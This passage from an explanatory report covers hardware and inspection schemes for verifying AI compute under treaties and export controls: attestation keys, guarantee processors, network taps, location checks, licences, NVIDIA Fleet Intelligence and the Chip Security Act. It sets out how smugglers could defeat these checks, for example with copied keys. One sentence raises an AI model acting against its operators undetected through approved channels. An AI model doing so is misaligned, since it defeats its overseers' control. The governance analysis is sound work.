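The first layer would go further than the attestation sold today. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the owner could not switch this off, the system software could record every job and sign a certificate for it. The state could not skip or delete a certificate, so work run in a second virtual machine would also be recorded. Baker and colleagues also consider chips that block forbidden work, so that even a hidden data centre could not be used to cheat.

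They doubt that current or next-generation AI chips are secure enough for this kind of verification, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. NVIDIA shipped roughly 4 million GPUs to data centres in 2023 and has sold many more since. Replacing just those 4 million, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

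Analog sensors avoid this cost because inspectors can attach them to existing machines. Hidden work takes time and electricity, so the declared jobs would look unusually slow or the chips would draw more power than those jobs need. To notice this, inspectors must know how efficiently the declared jobs could have run. If their estimate is accurate to within 5%, they have a good chance of detecting hidden work that uses 20% of the capacity, but not work that uses only 1%. Baker and colleagues accept that such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work.

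The layers also differ in readiness. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement, but expect that states could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until substantial further research is done. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified in the six layers, but these answers are outlines, and many of the technologies don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attack.

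### Who made the keys?

Gloria Z considers the origin of the identity keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA generated the keys for their own chips and run the authorities that certify them.

An inspected state with influence over the vendor therefore doesn't need to break into a chip. It could have the vendor certify a key that exists only on a government computer, then use that key to sign perfect reports. The other side has different worries:

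| Who can influence the vendor | What the inspecting state fears | What the inspected state fears |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected state | False certificates, and reports of work that never happened | Little from the vendor |
| The inspecting state | Little from the vendor | Hidden functions that leak weights or disable chips |
| A third state | The vendor secretly helping the inspected state | The vendor secretly helping the inspecting state |

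All three vendors are American. In an agreement between the United States and China, the first row would apply to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre, and the second to American inspectors looking at the same chips in China. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

One proposal is to spread the trust across more keys. For instance, inspectors from both states could watch as each chip received its identity, and each state could issue its own certificate. A report would be accepted only with both certificates, so neither state could fake a chip alone. This wouldn't help if someone later extracted the key from a real chip, as researchers have done with cheap equipment. Another approach derives the key from tiny random manufacturing differences in the chip, so nobody has to generate a key and install it. Even then, someone trustworthy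 has to record which keys belong to real chips.

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, so experts from any country can check them for mistakes and deliberate backdoors. According to Gloria Z, some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Openness also attracts testing. One expert told Baker and colleagues that a hardware security laboratory does 90% of its attack testing on open hardware because it is much easier to study.

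A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing its dopants, the impurities that control how transistors behave. They added no components and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Baker and colleagues say that checking a scanned chip against its published design is an unsolved problem. An open design for the root of trust also doesn't show who generated the keys, and the design of the GPU around it may still be secret.

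Nuclear arms control gives little reason to expect a quick solution. According to Cankaya, researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### Adding a guarantee processor to each chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, still think that such hardware is possible. They propose adding a separate processor to AI chips to check what each chip does. The design, known as flexHEG, would work like this:

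1. The manufacturer puts the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure.
2. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read the data and instructions.
3. The guarantee processor checks a claim, for example by counting the operations in a training run.
4. Guarantee processors in different enclosures exchange authenticated records and combine their counts.
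5. They sign a short statement, such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", without disclosing the exact number or anything else about the model.
6. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases its secrets, including the signing key. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The tamper circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a state might fear that its rival could wipe a whole data centre with one command.

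Under a treaty, the guarantee processors could prove how much computation went into a model. They could also require safety tests during training and stop the run if the model became too capable. A model could be restricted to approved machines that apply agreed safeguards. The chip's owner could set the rules alone, or a group of states could set them together. The same hardware could check a chip's location or require a licence.

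A guarantee processor that handles all the chip's traffic would be much better for completeness than an ordinary attestation report, because a hypervisor could not hide a second virtual machine from it. The states could verify that no model above the limit had ever been trained on a particular set of flexHEG devices. But this wouldn't cover the millions of existing chips that have no guarantee processor.

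The design also gives whoever approves firmware updates considerable power over another state's computers. For example, Petrie and colleagues suggest that each guarantee processor could require an update every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. The approver could then halt a rival's data centres by withholding updates. Requiring several states to approve each rule change would reduce the risk of abuse, but a state could still worry that the others would act together.

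Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this design is technically feasible, though early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Ansari is more cautious and says hardware that counts a chip's operations still needs research and development. Ansari's main objections to the design are that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's data through it reduces performance. Ansari also finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Hardware controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks that period could end before the mechanisms are ready.

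Ansari would settle for tamper-evident hardware, which shows if someone has opened it, rather than hardware that nobody can open. This seems more realistic against a state with good laboratories, but inspectors have to visit regularly to check for broken seals.

### Tapping the network and repeating the work

Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into processors that two rival states can both trust. In the alternative design, each state trusts only its own processors, and the two sides check each other's results. The only components both states must trust are simple optical parts, such as a fibre splitter, which consists of glass strands fused together to send one light signal to two places. Both sides can examine the splitter under a microscope.

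The system would work like this:

1. The inspected state puts a group of AI servers behind a boundary with only a few network links. For models answering users' requests, the group might contain a few hundred chips.
2. A tap on each link copies the traffic and computes hashes of it. The inspecting state supplies the tap, which is a simple device that nobody can reprogram.
3. Only the hashes leave the data centre. A splitter gives the inspected state a copy of the tap's output, so it can compute the same hashes and confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
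4. The inspected state stores the original traffic, along with a record of the job each part belongs to.
5. Later, inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The inspected state loads the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre.
6. At least three computer systems check that the traffic matches the hashes, repeat the declared computation and look for forbidden uses. The inspected state trusts one of them, the inspecting state another and a third party the last.
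7. If the systems agree, they release a short result to both states.

The hashes prevent the state from rewriting its records once it knows which ones the inspectors want. Suppose an entry records that model M answered a certain prompt. The three systems run M on that prompt and compare the answer with the recorded traffic. A mismatch may mean that the server used another model, that the entry lacks a necessary detail, or that something broke.

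Repeating the work requires fast AI chips, which the inspectors may not trust. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted computer send these chips the inputs but withhold the recorded answer. Without that answer to copy, a dishonest chip would have to do the computation to produce a match.

A state might also try to get data past the taps, for instance by radio or through power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could reduce these hidden channels to less than a few kilobits a second, which is a more realistic aim than blocking them completely.

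Taps record only traffic that crosses the boundary, so Cankaya suggests adding optional memory challenges. Inspectors fill a server's spare memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces of it under a strict deadline. Reading a server's own memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server adds roughly 1 to 2 microseconds. A late answer would suggest that the server was using the memory for something else. Cankaya knows of no experiment that has used this timing difference to distinguish one server's memory from another's.

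In principle, off-the-shelf parts would be enough to build the whole system. Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The complete system doesn't exist, and some parts still need engineering, including a fixed-circuitry filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic and power-line filters suited to mass production.

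### How many records to check

Inspectors can check a tiny share of the work and still have a good chance of finding a violation. If a fraction f of the records are bad and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If 1% of the records are bad and inspectors check 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Cankaya gives other examples:

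| Records checked | Chance of finding a violation in 1% of records | Chance of finding a violation in 0.1% of records |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 checks are about as informative for a billion records as for a million. The formula assumes that every check of a bad record exposes it. If a check exposed a bad record only half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding at least one when 1% of the records are bad.

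Sampling works best for detecting violations that use a lot of computing power, such as a large training run. It is poor at finding rare misuse of an approved model. If one request in a million helped design a weapon, checking 300 random requests would have about a 0.03% chance of finding one.

Sampling also can't find work that left no record. In Gloria Z's example, the 100 hidden chips are missing from the declaration, so inspectors could repeat every declared job and find them all accurate. Cankaya's taps improve on this by hashing everything that crosses a monitored link, including traffic from undeclared jobs. The state then has to explain whatever the inspectors pick, but chips outside the boundary still produce no hashes.

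### Replay and false alarms

One reader of the draft's forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, objected that repeating a computation exactly requires control over every piece of software involved, and that an update to any piece could break the match. Cankaya replied that several widely used programs already give repeatable results when running a finished model, and the reader accepted this. Training is harder to repeat because each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya suggests starting with finished models and auditing them after training until methods for checking the training itself are ready.

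False alarms may be a bigger problem. The isolated computers have to judge whether a use is forbidden, probably with the help of AI inspectors that sometimes make mistakes. If these inspectors wrongly flagged 1% of permitted records, 300 checks would produce about three alarms for an honest state and about six for a state cheating on 1% of its records. One audit of this size could not reliably tell the two apart, and the cheating state could blame its alarms on faulty software. Over 30,000 checks, about 300 alarms would be clearly distinguishable from about 600 if the false-alarm rate were known. Extensive testing to measure that rate before the treaty took effect would therefore be essential.

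The two states also need to agree in advance how to respond to an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation or more intrusive checks. If doubt remains, the inspectors could demand a temporary pause of the machines or impose partial penalties.

Another reader asked about an AI model that acts against its operators through approved channels. Its traffic would match the hashes, and the threat of discovery might not deter it. Cankaya's design relies on the cheaters being people who care about the consequences.

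### Data centres that nobody declared

Monitoring also gives a state a reason to move secret work elsewhere. A reader pointed out that Cankaya's system fails if a state can build data centres the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya agreed that chip tracking was very important but left it out of the design, saying the solutions were more political than technical.

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors track random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction, using identifiers that are hard to fake and perhaps cameras. Tracking is easier for new chips than for the millions already sold. Satellite images could reveal large buildings or unusual heat, though a state could put a data centre underground or spread the work across many small sites.

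Hiding a data centre also requires people, any of whom might reveal it. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and probably leave out many others, such as builders and maintenance staff. A whistleblower programme could offer rewards and regular private meetings with inspectors, so that the state could not easily silence its employees. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the inspected state's cooperation.

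These methods would also make the technical checks harder to defeat. A state would normally need help from engineers and factory staff to put a backdoor in a chip. One expert told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design usually requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail.

Nobody knows how well this would work against a determined state. A secret project could use a small, carefully chosen and closely watched team, so it may have fewer potential informants than the long contributor lists of public models suggest. Baker and colleagues expect the number to fall further as AI systems take over more of the research, although people may still have to build and maintain the data centres.

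## One security module for weight protection, export control and usage limits

Export control, like treaties, faces the problem of finding undeclared chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy them legally in another country and ship them on. In December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to a Senate committee that computers containing its chips had been smuggled into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he accepts that no company can stop smuggling alone.

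One proposal would build export control on the same hardware that protects model weights. Each AI chip would contain a single security module with several functions:

| Function | What the module does | Who mainly wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signs messages with a private key that never leaves the chip | Anyone who has to check the chip |
| Weight protection | Attests to the software before a key service releases the weight key | Developers |
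| Location | Answers timed challenges | Export authorities and treaty inspectors |
| Metering | Counts the chip's computation and signs the total | Regulators and treaty inspectors |
| Operating licence | Stops or slows the chip unless someone renews its permission to run | Export authorities and treaty partners |

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs already have the identity key and can attest to their firmware. The last three functions are hardware-enabled mechanisms, meaning they are built into a chip or its firmware and report on or restrict how the chip is used. Petrie and colleagues propose a more ambitious version of the same idea, a guarantee processor that would inspect everything entering or leaving an AI chip.

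### Proving location by signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that whoever sent it is nearby. An export authority could set up trusted servers, called landmarks, in known places. A check would go like this:

1. A landmark sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The module signs the nonce with the chip's identity key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.

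If the round trip takes time T and signals travel at speed v, then

distance ≤ v × T / 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. A reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request must therefore come from within 200,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,000 km. A careful authority would use 300,000 km a second, the speed of light in air, because a smuggler could build a radio link faster than fibre.

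Suppose a cloud company is allowed to use a chip in Malaysia, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore. Hainan, the closest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance by radio | Could the chip be in Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | Yes |

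Busy networks, indirect cables and slow signing all make a chip look further away than it is. The owner can also add delay, but can't make a distant chip respond sooner than the speed of light allows. The check can therefore show that a chip wasn't smuggled, but can't prove that it was. For example, a response after 25 ms might come from a chip in Hainan, or from one in Kuala Lumpur over a congested line.

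Signing has to be fast for the check to be useful. In the Proof-of-Guardrail experiments, signing an attestation report took about a tenth of a second, which is how long a signal takes to travel 10,000 km through fibre and back. The module could instead reply immediately with a short value computed from the nonce and a secret it already shared with the landmark, then sign a record of the exchange.

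Landmarks also have to be close to the chips they check. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a chip's reply within 1.4 ms to rule out that the chip is in China, even assuming signals travel no faster than they do in fibre.

Relaying the nonce doesn't defeat the timer. Suppose a smuggler moves the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leaves an ordinary computer behind to forward each nonce to it. The round trip by fibre adds at least 25 ms, so the chip fails the check.

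### How a copied key defeats the check

The timer measures the distance to whoever holds the identity key. If the smuggler copies that key out of the chip, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the nonce itself. Singapore is about 300 km away, so a validly signed answer might arrive after 4 ms. The timing would put the chip within 400 km of the landmark, even though the GPU was training models in Shenzhen.

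TEE.fail extracted an Intel key with equipment costing under $1,000, but not one from a GPU. A smuggler would have to repeat the work for each chip, but would own the chips and could take as long as necessary. Baker and colleagues' estimate implies a price of $30,000 per GPU, so the effort could easily be profitable.

The module also has to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor it identifies. If it were a separate component on the circuit board, the smuggler could remove it and leave it in Kuala Lumpur without extracting anything.

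A landmark could make copying less useful by adding a task with a strict deadline that needs a real GPU, such as a large calculation or a test of the chip's memory. But one real GPU could then answer for many missing ones, unless the landmark challenged all the GPUs at once. Simultaneous challenges would interrupt customers' work, so an authority would probably use them rarely and otherwise rely on site visits.

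### Metering and operating licences

A meter is a counter inside the module. It could count hours of use, which is simple, or arithmetic operations, which says more about what the chip could have trained. Suppose 1,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, run for 30 days at 40% of full speed:

1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is enough to reach the strict threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty. But each chip's counter would read only about 10<sup>21</sup>, whether the chip had helped train one large model or spent the month summarizing patient notes. A regulator would also need to know which chips worked together and what software they ran. The counter must keep its value through a power cut, and the owner must not be able to reset it to an earlier value.

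An operating licence turns the meter into a limit:

1. The module generates a nonce and sends it, signed, to the licensing authority.
2. The authority decides whether to renew. It might require a recent location check, for example.
3. If it agrees, it signs a licence for that chip and returns it.
4. The module checks the signature with a public key stored in the chip, then adds the allowance to its balance.
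5. The balance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the module stops or slows the chip.

licence = signature over (chip identity, nonce, allowance)

The chip identity prevents the owner from sharing one licence among many chips, and the nonce prevents them from loading it twice. Setting the allowance in operations avoids relying on a clock, which an owner might turn back. For the chip in this example, 7.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations would last 90 days at full speed.

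With only a location check, the authority has to investigate every chip that stops responding, whether it was smuggled, switched off or put behind a faulty network connection. If renewal depends on the check, a smuggled chip eventually stops working without the authority having to act. But legitimate chips also stop if they fail the check by mistake. If 4 million chips had to renew and 1% failed wrongly, 40,000 legitimate chips would go out of service, perhaps including those running the hospital's model.

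The licence also has the same weakness as the location check. In the Kuala Lumpur example, the computer with the copied key passes the check and receives a new licence. The smuggler forwards the licence to Shenzhen, where the real chip accepts it because the identity and nonce are correct.

### The case for combining the functions

Weight protection, export control and usage limits all need a secret key inside the chip, protected firmware and a way to sign messages. Designing those parts once should cost less than designing them separately for developers, export authorities and treaty inspectors. A testing laboratory would also have only one component to certify, so it could examine that component more thoroughly for the same money.

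The stronger argument is commercial, because owners have little reason to buy a chip that reports on them, but developers will pay for one that protects their weights. If one module does both, it could be in most data centres before any law requires location checks or a treaty requires metering. Ansari estimates that new hardware would take four years to reach enough data centres, so this could save a good deal of time.

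A commercial tool can acquire a regulatory purpose, as NVIDIA's monitoring software did. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced the software as an optional service for monitoring GPU health, with charts of temperature, power use and errors. Within a year, the company was requiring some foreign customers to use it as a measure against smuggling. A tool built only for regulation would probably have spread more slowly.

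### The case for keeping them apart

If every function depends on one module, a single flaw can break them all. Suppose instead that four functions each had their own module, with an independent 10% chance of a serious break in a given year. The chance of at least one break would be 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 34%, but the chance of all four breaking would be only 0.01%. One shared module with the same 10% risk would break less often, but each break would expose the weights and disable the export controls at once. The shared module's risk would probably be more than 10%, since it would contain more code and accept more kinds of message.

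Engineers can reduce this danger by deriving a separate key for each purpose from the chip's root secret:

location key = H(root secret || "location")

attestation key = H(root secret || "attestation")

Someone who steals the location key can't use it to compute the root secret, so the attestation key stays safe. This is good protection against a bug in the location software, but it does nothing against an attacker who physically extracts the root secret, because they can then compute every key.

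Owners are more likely to try to defeat the module if it restricts them. A developer that protects its weights in its own data centre wants the module to work, so it will install security updates and keep intruders away from the machines. Once the same module can report the chips to a government or turn them off, the developer may want it to fail, and a smuggler certainly will. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes a US criminal case in which prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that the scheme used replica servers to fool inspectors. People with that much at stake could fund extensive research into extracting keys, and thieves could then use the results against developers who had broken no rules.

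Supporters can reply that an owner who breaks the module also loses its benefits. If the vendor noticed the break and revoked the chip's certificate, developers' key services would no longer send the chip weights. That would deter a cloud company whose customers expect confidential computing, but not a smuggler whose customers train their own models or run models anyone can download.

The functions can also interfere with one another. Chinese developers can use restricted chips by renting them in another country instead of importing them. Confidential computing would hide such a customer's model and data from the cloud company, although the company would still know who was paying. A location check wouldn't detect the rental, because the chip would be where it should be. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, knowing where a chip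 is doesn't show who is using it.

Sharing an identity key between weight protection and location checks seems a reasonable compromise if their other keys are separate and the location check only reports. Adding an operating licence is much harder to justify on current hardware, because it gives owners the strongest reason to attack the module and adds a way to stop the chip.

### Who controls updates and licences

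A chip accepts new firmware if the update carries the right signature. The security module needs updates because researchers keep finding flaws, and without fixes it would soon be unsafe. But whoever holds the signing key can also change what the module does. A vendor could sell a chip whose module only reports location, then send an update that stops the chip from running in certain countries. A government with authority over the vendor could order such an update after the chips had left its territory.

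Whoever holds the key that signs licences could halt a rival's data centres by refusing to renew their licences. Whoever approves updates in Petrie and colleagues' design could do much the same. Someone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences to every smuggled chip until the authority replaced the key, which would take a firmware update to change the public key stored in each chip.

One remedy is to require several signatures. If any three of five parties could approve a renewal, no single party could block it, and a thief would have to steal three keys. The parties could also publish each firmware version in a transparency log before chips accept it, so a targeted update would leave evidence. Owners could also have the right to refuse updates, though the authority would then have to decide whether to keep licensing chips with known flaws. These measures limit secret or unilateral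 changes, but the fights over owner control of PCs in the 2000s suggest many buyers will object even to a well-run scheme.

China has already raised such objections. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and argued the following month that adding backdoors or kill switches would create a single point of failure.

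When NVIDIA announced its monitoring software that December, it repeated that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It said the software was opt-in and could read information from a GPU but not change its settings. Foreign buyers can't easily confirm the claim about the hardware, because the designs are proprietary.

An openly advertised operating licence would differ from a backdoor because the buyer would know about it and could agree to its terms. It would still be a kill switch in practice, because someone else could stop the chip by declining to renew the licence. NVIDIA's published position is therefore compatible with location checks in software, but not with the full module.

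### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence checks

The monitoring software is now called Fleet Intelligence. Its requirements have tightened in steps:

| Date | Status |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | NVIDIA announces an optional service |
| May 2026 | The service becomes generally available, free of charge |
| Early November 2026 | Bloomberg reports that Southeast Asian cloud companies must enrol to become official NVIDIA partners |
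| 30 November 2026 | NVIDIA says it will require the tool for all non-US "neocloud" providers |

NVIDIA said in its 30 November announcement that the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. It said the tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is about 2.5% of the roughly 4 million NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023 alone. NVIDIA also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

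The tool uses hardware attestation mainly to check identity and firmware. According to a technical post NVIDIA published in May, an open-source program on the server, called an agent, sends the GPU's signed measurements to NVIDIA's remote attestation service for checking, daily or on demand. This works on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. For Hopper chips, the tool has to rely on what the agent reports.

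According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, a guide for system administrators, this attestation applies only to machines that are not in confidential computing mode. A GPU in that mode can produce attestation reports for a key service, but not through Fleet Intelligence. An operator therefore has to choose between confidential computing and Fleet Intelligence's integrity check on each machine, so NVIDIA has not yet combined weight protection and export control as proposed.

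NVIDIA's technical post mentions "compute zones", groups of servers enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but gives no method for verifying location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the software estimates location from GPU data and network delay. Exame, citing Reuters, says that communication times with NVIDIA's servers can indicate which country a GPU is in. TecnoAndroid notes that NVIDIA has not announced when the new requirement starts or exactly how audits will check location.

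The agent runs on a computer that the operator controls. If the agent answers the timed message and the GPU's signed evidence arrives separately, the operator could run the agent in Kuala Lumpur and fetch the evidence from a GPU in Shenzhen, and both would look genuine. Preventing this would require the GPU itself to answer within the time limit, and NVIDIA has published nothing showing that it does.

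The operator can also remove the agent with one command. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the original tool unlikely to meaningfully limit smuggling because operators could decline it. Making it compulsory for neoclouds answers part of that objection, but TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what the penalties will be. Tom's Hardware also reports that NVIDIA doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

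Even so, the tool could make site inspections much better. An inspector can't tell by looking whether the servers in a rack are replicas. If each Blackwell GPU has to sign a fresh nonce while the inspector stands in front of it, an empty case will fail. She would need her own connection to each server, so that the operator couldn't forward the nonces elsewhere. NVIDIA could also compare the GPUs that report each day with those it sold to the customer, and ask about any that disappear.

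### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would have the Commerce Department introduce location verification, require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips, and order a study of further safeguards.

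Under the committee's text of the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could implement the Act without requiring any new function on the chip, because it would choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition of that term, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. The options include location signals from the chip, periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site, and company attestations, which here means statements by a company, not signed reports from hardware. News reports often describe the Act more narrowly, as a tracking mandate. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for example, says it would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors.

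The committee also gave the department more time than the original bill did:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| A rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
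| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" do so | Commerce "may" do so, up to two years after the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027 and any stronger one at the end of 2030. The basic mechanism would have to use techniques that were already feasible when the Act passed, which favours audits and software over a new hardware module.

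Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an operator who knows the date could bring in borrowed chips or replicas beforehand. The bill permits Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman would require this, because treaty inspectors could later use the records. The records would help with undeclared data centres, where other methods fail, but would not cover chips made outside US control.

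The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

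Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it is plausible because NVIDIA already markets Fleet Intelligence as software that can help customers verify where their chips are. The association's complaint that the methods are untested is still fair if it means they haven't been tested against an owner who tries to cheat, since catching a smuggler with a copied key is much harder than estimating an honest customer's location.

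Supporters want to pass the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In November, lawmakers circulated revised language from the Chip Security Act and three other chip bills. This followed a scandal over NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company under investigation for suspected smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions.

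Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*). He was not estimating the chances of this Act alone.

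As of 4 December 2026, Congress was still considering the chip bills, and the final text of the defence bill was due later that month. That text could differ from the committee's version in its choice of mechanisms and its deadlines. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect.

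## The trusted computing disputes of the 2000s and owner control

Requiring a licence to operate a GPU would limit what people can do with chips they own. Computer companies' plans to put attestation into ordinary PCs raised a similar prospect in the early 2000s and caused a long dispute. The dispute was about owner control, or whether a chip may send outsiders accurate reports against its owner's wishes. Some critics wanted owners to be able to make the chip send false reports. An auditor checking a developer's own data centre, however, needs chips whose reports the developer can't falsify.

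### From the Clipper chip to Palladium

The US government had already promoted a chip that served someone other than its owner. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys, so investigators with legal authority could listen. Private buyers could refuse it, and few wanted it. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while blocking investigators' access. The government abandoned the chip within a few years.

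The computer industry's project began in 1999, when Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA). The alliance designed the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip on the motherboard that stores keys, records boot measurements and can sign them. In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson suggests that Intel sought allies after the public reacted badly to the serial number in its Pentium III processors. IBM was selling laptops with the chip by May 2002. The Trusted Computing Group took over the alliance's work in 2003.

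Microsoft announced a more ambitious plan for Windows, called Palladium, in June 2002 and renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base the following January. Seth Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, a paper for the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), lists four features:

- memory that other programs can't read
- protected paths from the keyboard and to the screen
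- sealed storage, which only the program that encrypted a file can unlock, and only on the same machine
- remote attestation

Buyers could in principle avoid trusted computing, but a failed bill sponsored by Senator Fritz Hollings would, in Anderson's account, have made it compulsory in all consumer electronics.

### What the critics feared

Anderson argued that trusted computing would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. Film and music companies wanted to use it to prevent copying, but he expected it to affect competition more. In 2003 a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office could install another program, retrain its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it documents that only approved software could open, the firm would first need a signed certificate from each client. According to the economic theory Anderson cites,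 a software company is worth about as much as it would cost all its customers to switch, so a company that makes switching harder can charge more.

Owners could turn the TPM off, but Anderson expected that they would then lose access to protected files and bank accounts, and he thought these consequences might be intolerable by 2008. He also warned that courts could order banned documents deleted from every PC. At a symposium in Berlin, he imagined an American president having a button to turn off all the PCs in China, and a heckler asked about a similar button for Europe.

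In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objects to trusted computing on principle. He calls it "treacherous computing" because the computer keeps keys secret from its owner and uses them to enforce other people's rules. An employee who leaked an email ordering something illegal might find that the reporter's computer could not open it. Programs could also download new rules at any time, and users who depended on a program would have to accept them.

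Schoen was more sympathetic, believing that the hardware could make PCs safer, and he corrected the common belief that the new machines would refuse to run unapproved programs. But he objected to attestation that owners could not falsify. Some online banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and customers got around this by setting other browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. A bank that demanded attestation would detect the false identification, and it could turn away anyone who declined to attest. Of the three critics' arguments, Schoen's matters most for AI hardware because it depends only on how attestation works, whereas much of Anderson's and Stallman's case depended on predictions about what companies would do with it.

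### Owner override

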